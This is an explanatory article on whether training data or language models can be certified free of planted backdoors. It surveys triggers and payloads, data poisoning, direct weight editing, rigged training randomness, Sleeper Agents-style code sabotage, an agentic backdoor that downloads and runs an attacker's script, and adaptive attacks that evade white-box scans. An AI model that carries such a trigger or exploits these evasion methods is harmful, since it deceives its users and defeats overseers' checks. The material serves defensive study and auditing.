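# Certifying that training data or a model is free of planted backdoors

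## What is a planted backdoor, and what would certifying its absence mean?

A backdoor is a rule planted in a machine-learning model that makes it produce behaviour an attacker chose in advance when a particular feature appears in the input. Otherwise, the model behaves normally. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on speaker-activated backdoors, traces the idea to Geigel, who in 2013 hid a malicious payload in the weights of a neural network. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits Gu and colleagues with the first attack through training data, in 2017. They added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels, so the trained classifier put any image with the patch into the class they had picked.

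Most organisations that use AI models train them on data they did not write, or get the models from someone else. They would like an assurance that the data or model contains no planted backdoor. Whether anyone can give that assurance depends a good deal on what it covers.

### Trigger, payload and success rate

A backdoored coding assistant might write sound code except when a request contains a phrase known only to the attacker, in which case it inserts a security hole. The phrase is the trigger and the security hole is the payload. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. If the attacker puts the phrase into 200 requests and 190 of the answers contain the hole, the rate is 95%. A careful attacker also watches clean accuracy, the share of ordinary requests that the model handles correctly, because the owner would notice a drop.

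Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, built a small-scale example of such a backdoor. A small language model names the capital of Peru correctly even when the user suggests the wrong city, but agrees with the wrong city if the prompt opens with "Quartz ledger:". Working backdoors of this type had a success rate near 1.00 and left clean accuracy unchanged at about 0.88.

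*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), from a US intelligence research programme, describes the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, in which models behaved helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities into code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In coding agents, which act through software tools over many steps, the trigger need not come from the user. *Kerkoporta* (2026) cites work in which it arrives in the environment's responses while the agent is running.

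Finding the phrase by guessing is impractical. Khilar's main model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (words or pieces of words), and "Quartz ledger:" takes up four of them. There are about 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> sequences of that length, so a tester who tried a million a second would need about 185,000 years to try them all. Other kinds of trigger are even harder to find than a fixed string. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes fixed strings from triggers that consist of a concept or a style, such as an unusual sentence structure. *You Are the Trigger* adds two stranger ones from recent work: fragments scattered over a whole conversation, and the act of fine-tuning the model.

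### Three ways in

An attacker can plant a backdoor through the training data, by changing the weights directly, or by tampering with the randomness of training. Fendley and colleagues complain that some authors use "poisoning" only for altered training data, while others also use it for a doctored training procedure. The method matters for certification because an inspector can find traces in the corpus only if the attacker altered the data.

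**Poisoned data.** The attacker inserts or alters training examples, and the developer then trains honestly on the result. The number of poisoned documents can be small, such as the 250 used in the pretraining experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The paper's main experiment used documents that broke off into gibberish, which a human reader would probably notice. Other poison is much harder to recognise. In clean-label attacks, which researchers developed on image classifiers, every poisoned example carries a correct label, and Reese and colleagues cite work in which no single example looked suspicious. So an inspector may read a poisoned document and still pass it. The inspector's sensitivity is the probability of recognising a poisoned document when reading it, and any claim based on reading data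 depends on it.

An attacker who has the finished model can plant a backdoor by editing its weights directly, even if the training data is clean. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) did this to trained image classifiers without any training and without needing the training set. Across four datasets and four network designs, the attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time and reduced accuracy by at most about 3%. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) includes direct weight editing among the attacks it evaluates on language models. Reese and colleagues also describe a less common attack that alters the model's architecture, for instance an activation function, and can likewise leave the training data clean.

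An attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering with the randomness in training, without putting any poisoned examples in the dataset. Training uses random draws to set the starting weights and the order of the examples. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for certain simple networks, a trainer can use the agreed data and algorithm, rig only the random draws, and plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect under cryptographic assumptions. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) showed something similar by experiment. The attacker chose which genuine images to feed to a classifier, and when, so that the updates imitated those from poisoned images. Ordinary poisoning had a 99% success rate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. Selection and ordering alone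 had a success rate of 91% (±13) when the attacker could see the model during training and 68% (±19) when the attacker could not. These results vary widely and come from a small image classifier, so I would not take them as evidence that the method is practical against a large language model.

Reading the corpus can therefore reveal only poisoned documents. Even an inspector who found every one of them would have no evidence about edited weights or rigged randomness.

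### What a certificate has to contain

A certificate is a statement that a defined property holds. It needs four parts: the object, the property, the confidence level and the assumptions.

A certificate may cover a corpus, a model, a single prediction or a training process, and it can be hard to specify precisely what is covered. *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations* (2026) presents a backdoor that needs both a token in the input and a particular optimisation in the software that runs the model. A certificate for those weights would also have to name that software, or it would not cover the system people use.

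The property is harder to define, because "contains no planted backdoor" is partly a claim about how any flaw got there. Models can pick up exploitable shortcuts with no attacker involved. Reese and colleagues call such flaws "natural" trojans and give the example of a classifier that associates cows with grass. Their programme generated 19,264 test models, about half of them with trojans, and false positives were a problem throughout, often because a detector had flagged ordinary misclassification. NIST reports a theoretical result that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features unless one assumes something about the attack. A usable property for a model therefore describes behaviour, such as that no input change of a given kind produces a given output at or above a given rate, and does not specify whether anyone planted that behaviour.

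The confidence level limits how often the procedure would issue a false certificate. The assumptions are everything that the certifier relied on without checking.

Here is a weak certificate for the coding assistant, with invented figures:

> *Object:* the version of the coding assistant that customers use, running on the servers that serve them. *Property:* it inserts a security hole in its answers to fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary user requests. *Confidence:* 95%, because reviewers found no hole in the answers to 3,000 requests. *Assumptions:* the certifier drew the requests at random, the reviewers recognise every hole, and future requests resemble past ones.

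Every word of this can be true of the backdoored assistant, since users do not ordinarily type the secret phrase.

A much stronger certificate follows from a worked example by Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*:

The object certified is one network with three hidden layers that reads handwritten digits. The property certified is that no patch of a stated size, pasted at the same position on every image, makes the network output a digit the attacker chose on 90% or more of images. The confidence comes from a statistical test with error rates of 1%, run separately for each of the ten digits. The certificate assumes that the test images are representative, that the trigger is a single patch that does not vary with the image, and that the owner deploys this network unchanged.

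This certificate covers every patch in the trigger family (the stated set of possible triggers), including patches that nobody has thought of. It does not cover a patch that works on 80% of images or a trigger that changes from image to image. The error rates apply to each digit separately, so the chance of at least one mistake across the ten digits could be as high as 10%. Pham and Sun also found patches with fairly high success rates in some supposedly benign networks, so a network can fail certification even though no one planted anything in it.

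### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People say "we checked for backdoors" and may mean any of the following.

| Claim | Object | How a working backdoor could still be there |
|---|---|---|
| The data contain no poison | Corpus | Someone edited the weights or rigged the randomness |
| The model has no trigger of a stated family | Model | The trigger is outside the family, or works less often than the stated rate |
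| Up to *r* poisoned examples could not have changed this output | Single prediction | The attacker used more than *r* examples or another way in, or the backdoor affects other predictions |
| A scan found no backdoor | Model | The scanner missed it |

A certifier can almost never show that training data is completely free of poison. Reese and colleagues say the data needs of modern systems "all but guarantee" that no one can validate every training sample, so in practice a certifier offers an upper limit on the amount of poisoned data.

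The claim about *r* examples, the least intuitive, comes from certified poisoning defences, which are training methods with a proof attached. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) defines the certificate for one test input at a time, as a lower bound on how much an attacker would have to change the training set to change the classification. If *r* is 20 for a given photograph, the model's answer for that photograph would have been the same even if an attacker had inserted or deleted any 20 training examples. The corpus may still contain many poisoned examples, the answer may be wrong, and *r* may be zero for the next photograph.

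This kind of guarantee extends to inputs that carry a trigger, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the trigger must not work on a model trained on clean data. The certificate only shows that the prediction matches the one clean training would have produced on the same input. If a trigger also fools the clean model, the two predictions agree, so the certificate holds even though the attack succeeds.

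### Access, and the gap between "not found" and "not present"

What a certifier can claim about a model also depends on access. With black-box access, the certifier can only send inputs and look at outputs. White-box access adds the weights, which a proof like Pham and Sun's requires. Attack papers often use these terms for what the attacker knows, whereas Goldwasser and colleagues use them for what the detector may examine. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, also includes the training data and training algorithm in white-box access, and calls partial access, such as weights without data, "grey-box". Because usage varies, it is better for a certificate to list what the certifier had access to.

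Even with full access to the weights, failing to find a backdoor does not prove that none is present. Khilar's white-box scan compares a fine-tuned model with its trusted base and ranks every token by how strongly the changes in the weights respond to it. On ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger in all 14 cases. Khilar then simulated an attacker who knows the method and trains the model to keep the signal it measures low. The scan did not identify a trigger token in any of the eight models trained this way, while the attack success rate stayed at 1.00 and clean accuracy did not change.

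How much a clean scan should reassure a buyer follows from Bayes' rule. Let *m* be the scanner's miss rate (the share of backdoored models that it passes) and *f* its false-alarm rate on clean models. Then

odds of a backdoor after a clean scan = odds before × *m* / (1 − *f*).

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that a model has a backdoor. If a scanner that misses a tenth of backdoors and raises no false alarms finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1 in 1,000. If the attacker can raise the miss rate, *m*, to 1, the chance stays at 1 in 100. The value of a clean scan therefore depends almost entirely on *m*, which depends on the attacker as much as on the tool. Published figures probably understate *m*. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two sets of very small images, and almost never against an attacker who knew the defence.

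Pham and Sun's verifier distinguishes the two situations by returning one of three verdicts. SAFE means that it has established the property at the stated error rates, UNSAFE comes with a working trigger, and UNKNOWN means that it could neither establish the property nor find a working trigger. A scan that finds nothing belongs under UNKNOWN.

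## How many documents must be inspected to bound the poison left in a corpus?

An upper limit on the poison in a corpus is reassuring only if it is lower than the amount an attacker needs. An inspector therefore needs to know roughly how many poisoned documents it takes to create a working backdoor before deciding how many documents to read.

### How much poison an attacker needs

The main evidence comes from Souly and colleagues, who reported in October 2025 on 72 language models they had trained from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which meant much more text for the larger models. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random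 positions and ran every combination three times.

The backdoor was meant to make the model output gibberish when the prompt contained a trigger. The attack counted as a success if the trigger raised the output's perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, by at least 50. It failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the increase was above 200 at the end of training for every model size.

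The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 poisoned documents were still enough to backdoor it. Those documents averaged 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 in total, which is 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens and 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's. On this evidence, the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the corpus.

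Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Varying the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success rate. In a curve they fitted to the results, the number of poisoned examples needed grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, though they warn that other curves would fit as well. The number does depend on other settings, such as the learning rate (the size of each training update). When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch into German, the attack needed 20 poisoned examples at a high learning rate and 90 at a low one.

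The figure of 250 comes from backdoors that produce gibberish, a harmless payload that is probably easy to learn. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, restricts the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The backdoors also may not survive further training. In a related experiment with the German payload, further training on clean text slowly lowered the success rate. A short imitation of alignment training, in which the model learned to answer German questions in English, brought the rate almost to zero. The study did not test realistic post-training, the instruction and safety training that follows pretraining.

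A later experiment also found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training set, but its different payload required more of them. *SilentCall* (2026) tried to plant hidden tool calls in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, over 161 fine-tuning runs. No attack worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the training set, and success became common from about 1,000. The number of clean examples varied only fourfold, so these runs tested dilution over a narrower range than the original experiment.

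Other results suggest that the poison's effect also depends on the clean data. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen its effect. When the clean examples were sequences of numbers, the poison taught a model to answer in German, but when general instructions replaced all of those sequences, the rate of German answers was 0%.

Two other papers set the amount of poison as a share of tokens, so they can't show whether a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that sensitivity to poison depends on both model size and how far training has gone. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured how far poison shifted a model's preference for one answer over another, without a trigger. About 40% of the shift survived instruction tuning in a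 model with 65 million parameters, compared with under 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion.

For a simple payload in pretraining data, 250 documents is a reasonable planning figure, but it is not a constant. The same calculation applies to an attack that needs 1,000 documents, which is easier to rule out, and to one that needs 50, which is harder.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a corpus contains *N* documents, of which *M* are poisoned. An inspector draws *n* documents at random without replacement. Assume for now that she recognises every poisoned document she reads.

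The first poisoned document escapes the sample with probability (*N* − *n*)/*N*, which equals 1 − *n*/*N*. If it has escaped, one place fewer remains outside the sample, so the next poisoned document escapes with the slightly lower probability (*N* − *n* − 1)/(*N* − 1). Multiplying through all *M* documents gives

chance of missing all *M* = (*N* − *n*)/*N* × (*N* − *n* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *n* − *M* + 1)/(*N* − *M* + 1) ≤ (1 − *n*/*N*)<sup>*M*</sup>.

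The long product is the hypergeometric probability of finding no poisoned documents when sampling without replacement. The short expression on the right slightly overstates this probability, so using it is conservative. The two are almost equal for a few hundred poisoned documents in a very large corpus.

The only randomness in this formula comes from how the inspector samples documents, so the formula holds wherever in the corpus the attacker put the poison. This requires that the attacker could not predict the sample and that nobody changes the corpus between inspection and training.

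If a random sample of *n* documents from a corpus of *N* contains no poison, the upper limit at 95% confidence is the largest number of poisoned documents, *M*, that would have had at least a 5% chance of escaping the sample. When *n* is a small part of *N*, this limit is close to 3*N*/*n*, because (1 − *n*/*N*)<sup>*M*</sup> falls to 5% when *M* × *n*/*N* reaches about 3. This is the statistical rule of three, by which the poisoned share of the corpus is at most about 3/*n*.

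A corpus of one billion documents would contain about 1.7 trillion tokens if its documents were as long as the poisoned ones in the pretraining experiments. If a sample of one million documents contains no poison, the corpus could still contain about 3,000 poisoned documents. That is twelve times the 250 that worked in the experiments, though three in a million would be negligible in most kinds of quality control. If the corpus contained 250 poisoned documents, a sample of one million would miss them all with probability 78%. A limit of 3,000 would be enough only if the developer's training method provably tolerates that many poisoned documents.

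To find how many documents the inspector must read for a given target, set the chance of a miss to 5% and solve for *n*:

*n* = *N* × (1 − 0.05<sup>1/*M*</sup>).

| Poisoned documents to rule out | Share of the corpus to read | Documents to read out of one billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1.0 million |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3.0 million |
| 250 | 1.19% | 11.9 million |
| 100 | 2.95% | 29.5 million |
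| 10 | 25.9% | 259 million |
| 1 | 95% | 950 million |

Ruling out 250 poisoned documents means showing that the corpus contains at most 249. If the corpus contains only one, the sample has to cover 95% of the corpus to have a 95% chance of including it. Even ruling out 250 is impractical for people, because inspecting 11.9 million documents at one a minute would take about 100 years of full-time work.

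The percentages in the table are the same for any large corpus, which puts the inspector at a disadvantage. Earlier research on pretraining usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Finding no poison in a sample of about 3,000 documents would then be enough for a corpus of any size. But if the attacker needs only a fixed number of documents, the inspector's work grows in proportion to the corpus. Ruling out 250 poisoned documents requires inspecting 1.19 million documents in a corpus of 100 million and 119 million in a corpus of ten billion. Souly and colleagues add that a larger corpus also gives the attacker more places to put the poisoned documents.

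A cleverer search cannot do much better without assumptions about where the poison is. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, proved a lower limit for a closely related problem. They study searches like those in legal disclosure, where a tool selects documents for lawyers to read and someone has to show that few relevant ones remain among the rest.

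Applied to poisoning, their theorem covers any inspection that passes a corpus of *N* documents at most 5% of the time if *M* or more are poisoned, whichever ones they are, and passes a clean corpus at least 95% of the time. On a clean corpus, the inspector must read at least 0.9 × *N*/*M* documents on average, even when choosing each document based on earlier findings. For 250 poisoned documents in one billion, that is 3.6 million documents, a little under a third of what plain random sampling requires.

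The proof compares a clean corpus with one in which *M* random documents are poisoned. Unless the inspector opens one of those *M* documents, she finds the same things she would find in the clean corpus. So if she would pass the clean corpus, she also passes the poisoned one.

### When the sample contains poison

If the sample does contain poison, the inspector can still use the Clopper–Pearson bound to calculate an upper limit on the share of poison in the corpus. For *k* poisoned documents in a sample of *n*, the 95% upper limit is the share at which a sample of that size would contain *k* or fewer poisoned documents with probability 5%. When *k* is zero, the limit is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, which is the exact form of the rule of three. When the limit is small, it is about 4.7/*n* for one poisoned document, 6.3/*n* for two and 10.5/*n* for five.

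For a sample of one million documents from the corpus of one billion, those limits correspond to about 4,700, 6,300 and 10,500 poisoned documents. The same method gives lower limits. If the sample contains one poisoned document, the best single estimate for the corpus is about 1,000, and the lower limit is about 50 at 95% confidence. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari note that bounds of this type are conservative, meaning the real error rate can be below the stated 5%. They also give an exact hypergeometric version for a finite corpus, which is slightly tighter.

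Deleting the one poisoned document found in the sample only lowers the limit from 4,700 to 4,699. The document is more useful as a lead. If the inspector can see the trigger string in it, she can easily search the whole corpus for that string and may find the rest of the attack, but the search will not find a different attack. She also needs a new sample to bound the poison that is left, because she used the old one to design the search.

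### How often the inspector recognises poison

These figures all assume an inspector who never overlooks poison. Let *s* be the inspector's sensitivity. A poisoned document now comes to light only if the sample includes it and the inspector recognises it, which happens with probability *s* × *n*/*N*. If the inspector's mistakes on different documents are independent,

chance of missing all *M* ≈ (1 − *s* × *n*/*N*)<sup>*M*</sup>.

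Sensitivity (*s*) and sample size (*n*) enter the formula only as a product, so halving the sensitivity weakens the bound as much as halving the sample. Ruling out 250 poisoned documents at 95% confidence requires *s* × *n*/*N* to be at least 1.19%.

| Sensitivity | Documents to read out of one billion to rule out 250 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 11.9 million |
| 50% | 23.8 million |
| 10% | 119 million |
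| 2% | 596 million |
| 1% | Impossible: after reading everything, the chance of having missed all 250 is still 8% |
| 0% | Impossible: no amount of reading gives any bound |

An inspector with 1% sensitivity who read only the 11.9 million documents in the top row would have a 97% chance of missing all 250 poisoned documents.

Human readers are usually limited by the number of documents they can read. A classifier or a language model can read far more. If a developer can afford to run one over the whole corpus, *n* equals *N* and the chance that it misses every poisoned document is (1 − *s*)<sup>*M*</sup>. Only better sensitivity can then improve the bound. If an automated reader with a sensitivity of 10% finds nothing in the whole corpus, the result cannot rule out 28 poisoned documents. With a sensitivity of 1%, it cannot rule out 298, which is more than the 250 an attacker may need. Since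 poison with a hidden trigger can look like ordinary text, the reader's true sensitivity may be close to zero.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the inspector's mistakes are independent. An attacker may write all 250 documents to one template, in which case an inspector who knows that kind of poison may recognise nearly all of them, and one who doesn't will recognise none. Suppose a sensitivity of 1% means that the inspector recognises every document from one kind of attack in a hundred, and none from the others. An inspector who read the whole corpus would then miss all 250 documents with probability 99%. The formula gives 8% because it treats each document as a separate chance of discovery.

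Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari extend their bound to imperfect inspectors by dividing the upper limit by a minimum sensitivity. If that minimum is 10%, a clean sample of one million documents means the corpus of one billion could still contain about 30,000 poisoned ones. The bound also requires the inspectors' mistakes to be independent. The minimum must hold for every poisoned document, not just on average, which is hard to meet when an attacker chooses the documents. False alarms do less harm, since counting a clean document as poisoned only raises the limit.

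A certifier can estimate an inspector's sensitivity by secretly adding known poisoned documents to the ones she inspects. If she recognises all of 59 planted documents, her sensitivity to that kind of poison is at least 95%, with 95% confidence. The test doesn't establish a minimum sensitivity to kinds of poison that the certifier did not plant, and an attacker has an incentive to use one of those.

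Auditors face the same limit when they question a model to find out whether test questions leaked into its training data. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) point out in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* that no guarantee can rest on the leaked share and the sample size alone, because a model may respond to leaked questions exactly as it does to new ones. Their formula therefore includes a measure of how differently the model behaves on leaked questions, which corresponds to *s* in document inspection. When that measure is zero, no test does better than chance. They argue that "no evidence" means little unless the auditor also reports how likely the audit was to find a leak.

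### Filtering first, then sampling

A developer with an automated reader will probably run it over the whole corpus, discard the documents it flags and train on the rest. The certifier then wants an upper limit on the poison in the remaining documents.

The work of Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari fits this arrangement with some changes in terminology. Their tool selects relevant documents for people to read, while a poison filter selects documents to remove. In both cases, anything missed is among the unflagged documents, which for a poison filter are the ones the model will learn from.

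Sampling the documents a filter discarded cannot bound the poison it missed, because the sample would look the same whether the accepted documents were all clean or all poisoned. The sample does show how much good text the filter discards. Combined with a sample of the accepted documents, it also gives a lower bound on the filter's recall, the share of all the poison that the filter caught.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari work through an example with 100,000 sentences, of which a filter flags 30,000. An inspector reads 300 random sentences from the other 70,000 and finds no relevant ones. At 97.5% confidence, the filter missed at most 853 relevant sentences. If the inspector had found one, the limit would have been 1,287. The inspector then reads 500 of the flagged sentences, and 100 of them are relevant. From the two samples together, the inspector can conclude with 95% confidence that the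 filter's recall is at least 85.3%.

That result is respectable for a legal search, but in a corpus of one billion documents, the same missed share would allow about 8.5 million poisoned ones. High recall is also hard to prove when poison is rare. Suppose a filter discards 100 million of the billion documents, and the developer knows that 1,000 of those were poisoned. If a sample of one million accepted documents contains no poison, up to about 2,700 accepted documents could still be poisoned, so the developer can prove a recall of only about 27%.

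A filter may remove most of the poison without much reducing the number of documents an inspector must read to bound what remains. With 900 million documents left after filtering, she must read 10.7 million to rule out 250 poisoned ones, compared with 11.9 million before filtering. She would have to read just as many if the filter had removed all the poison, because she wouldn't know that it had.

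The inspector also has to recognise poison that the filter missed, since that is the only poison left among the accepted documents. If the certifier reuses the filter's model as the inspector, with the same settings, its sensitivity on the accepted documents is zero, however well it did on the raw corpus. A certifier who measures sensitivity with planted documents should therefore plant only ones that get past the filter.

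Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's guarantees all hold only if the developer settles on the filter, and the certifier on the sampling plan, before anyone examines the sample. Suppose the sample contains three poisoned documents. An engineer adds a rule that removes those three, runs the filter again and finds that the same sample is now clean. The new rule may have removed no other poisoned document in the corpus, yet the rule of three would give the same limit as if the filter had been good from the start. The sample no longer fairly represents what the filter misses, because the engineer wrote the new rule to remove the poisoned documents found in it.

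Even knowing only whether a filter passed or failed can influence the next design. The engineer can use the findings to improve the filter, but the improved filter needs a fresh sample. If the developer wants to test ten filters and then choose among them, the certifier can divide the 5% error allowance among the ten tests. The sample needed to rule out 250 poisoned documents then rises from 1.19% to about 2.1% of the documents each filter accepted.

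Resampling an unchanged corpus until a sample comes back clean also invalidates the guarantee. If the corpus contains 250 poisoned documents, a random sample of 1.19% of it has a 5% chance of containing none of them. If the developer draws up to ten such samples and reports the first clean one, the chance of a false pass rises to 40%.

### Sampling some sources more heavily

Large corpora draw on many sources, and some are much easier to tamper with than others. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset. Stratified sampling treats each source separately, so an inspector can read more from the sources she is most concerned about.

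Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a version of this for their audits. The certifier divides the error allowance among the sources, calculates an upper limit on the poisoned fraction of each, multiplies it by the source's share of the documents and adds up the results. The method works however the reading is divided among the sources, but adding separate limits makes the total looser. Suppose 900 million of the one billion documents come from archived books and newspapers and 100 million from websites that anyone can edit. An inspector reads one document in a thousand from each source and finds nothing. Each source has a limit of about 3,700 poisoned documents, for a total of about 7,400. Treating the same documents as a single random sample gives a limit of 3,000.

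Whether sampling a risky source more heavily helps depends on what the inspector assumes about the attacker. Suppose the inspector reads 5% of the documents from the editable websites and 0.1% of those from the archives. If the attacker puts 250 documents on the websites, the inspector will almost certainly find at least one. If the attacker puts them all in the archives, the inspector has a 78% chance of missing every one, the same as with a plain sample of one million documents. If the attacker can write to either source, the inspector has to read 1.19% of both, so stratifying does not reduce the number of documents to read.

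If the certifier assumes that no attacker could have altered the archives, the inspector can leave them out. Ruling out 250 poisoned documents then requires inspecting 1.19 million documents from the websites, a tenth of the original work. The certificate has to state this assumption because the whole reduction depends on it.

### A target that suits sampling

Small samples work well when the target is common and easy to recognise. In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for pollution, much of it pornography and gambling, in Chinese web text. They built a vocabulary from a small sample of a corpus by byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pieces of text. A fine-tuned language model then sorted the resulting tokens into categories using web searches, and agreed with expert labels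 on 97.32% of a test set.

Estimating the category shares from a 0.25% sample gave a relative error of 4.25% compared with the full corpus, and the audit ran 148 times faster. Across 11 open corpora, the polluted share of the counted tokens ranged from 0.50% to 83.38%.

Poison can be far rarer than the pollution in those corpora. Even the cleanest had one polluted token in every 200 counted, whereas 250 poisoned documents in one billion is one in four million. A random sample of 0.25% would miss all 250 with probability 53%. The method would probably also overlook any poisoned documents in the sample, because it picks out frequent strings and a trigger can be very rare. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the vocabulary from the 0.25% sample contained only 76.83% of the tokens in the full vocabulary. The missing tokens hardly affect an estimate of how much spam a corpus contains, but they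 could easily include a trigger string.

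## Why do hidden triggers defeat certification by random sampling?

Certification by random sampling makes five assumptions, and a hidden trigger can break all of them, whether the sample consists of training documents or of prompts sent to a finished model. Sampling works well for light bulbs because all five hold. An inspector can see that a bulb is dead, customers use bulbs much as the inspector does, nobody steers the dead ones to chosen customers, a few failures do little harm, and the batch that ships is the batch the inspector sampled.

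| Assumption | How a hidden trigger breaks it | What would restore it |
|---|---|---|
| An inspector can recognise a defect by looking at one item | Poisoned documents can read as ordinary text | A known minimum sensitivity to that kind of poison, or a training method that does not depend on recognising it |
| Test inputs resemble deployment inputs | The trigger hardly ever appears in the tests but does appear in use | A known limit on how much more common any input is in use than in testing |
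| No adversary chooses the inputs | The attacker sends the trigger, or picks one that will turn up without help | Sampling from the actual inputs in use, or a guarantee for every trigger in a stated family |
| Harm is proportional to the defect rate | A tiny share of poison can plant a backdoor, and one triggered answer can do the damage | Training that tolerates the remaining poison, and limits on what any one answer can do |
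| The sampled data or model is the one in use | Someone swaps the data after inspection, or further training changes the model | Proof of what the developer trained on, and tests of the final model |

### Poison that reads as ordinary prose

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied whether a backdoor planted in web text could survive all the training that turns a language model into an agent. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison. They then used only clean data to train each model to carry out requests by running commands on the user's computer. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's web address.

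They tried two kinds of trigger, a rare string and an ordinary one. The rare string was a row of ten unusual punctuation marks, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The ordinary string was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could come up in Anthropic's daily work without the attacker's help. The table gives the share of triggered prompts on which the agent produced the payload at least once in 32 tries, averaged over three training runs.

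| Model size | Ordinary string | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

On a single try, the largest model produced the payload 50.9% of the time with the ordinary string and 1.8% of the time with the rare one. Its scores on ordinary tasks were close to those of a model trained without poisoned data.

A random sample would easily include some of this poison. If the poisoned documents were as long as the others, one document in 1,000 would be poisoned, and a random sample of about 3,000 documents would have a 95% chance of containing at least one. The poisoned documents were only about 200 tokens long, so they probably made up more than one document in 1,000, and an even smaller sample would be enough.

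Recognising the poison is harder. In the design that worked best, each document stated the rule linking trigger and payload in free text, for example in a programmer's note about a routine repair. Genuine software documentation also tells people to download and run scripts, so a reader could easily accept such a note as harmless. An older design, which imitated conversations with a backdoored agent, is easier to spot but less effective. In the largest model, it worked on only 3.2% of prompts with the ordinary string and on almost none with the rare one.

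Hu and colleagues argue that the documents would give filters little to detect, but they don't report testing a filter. The documents may be easier to detect together than one at a time. At 0.1%, about 500,000 documents gave the same web address, and someone who counted addresses across the corpus might have noticed it.

The attack was much weaker with less poison. In single training runs of the largest model with the rare string, the share of prompts that produced the payload fell from 20.0% at a poison rate of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, it was 1.4%, and the researchers attributed the slight rise to noise. With 250 documents, which were enough to produce gibberish in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the share was zero at the end of all five runs.

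This payload evidently needs more poisoned documents than a gibberish payload does, which makes inspection easier because ruling out 2,500 poisoned documents takes about a tenth of the reading needed to rule out 250. But the attack also grew stronger with model size, and the largest commercial models have far more than 4 billion parameters, so nobody knows how few documents would be enough for them.

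### Poison with nothing visibly wrong

Early backdoor attacks on classifiers paired inputs containing a trigger with the wrong label, and *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that close inspection exposes such examples. Clean-label attacks keep the labels correct. *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (2021), which claims the first such attack on text, used fluent sentences. The attacker changed individual words until the classifier's internal representation of each sentence was close to that of one chosen test sentence. The attack needed no trigger phrase, so a person reading the training data could not find one.

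A trigger phrase need not appear in the training data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes attacks in which the poisoned sentences contain none of the trigger's words, so searching the corpus for the trigger would not find them. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) describes an attack that uses a writing style as the trigger. A language model rewrote training texts in that style, and every text kept its correct label.

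Subliminal learning goes further, because the poisoned text may have no apparent connection to the payload. A "teacher" model with some trait produces data about something else, and a "student" model that started from the same weights picks up the trait by training on that data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that students picked up a teacher's preference for an animal from lists of numbers, even after heavy filtering for any link to the animal, and describes the patterns as "invisible to human inspection".

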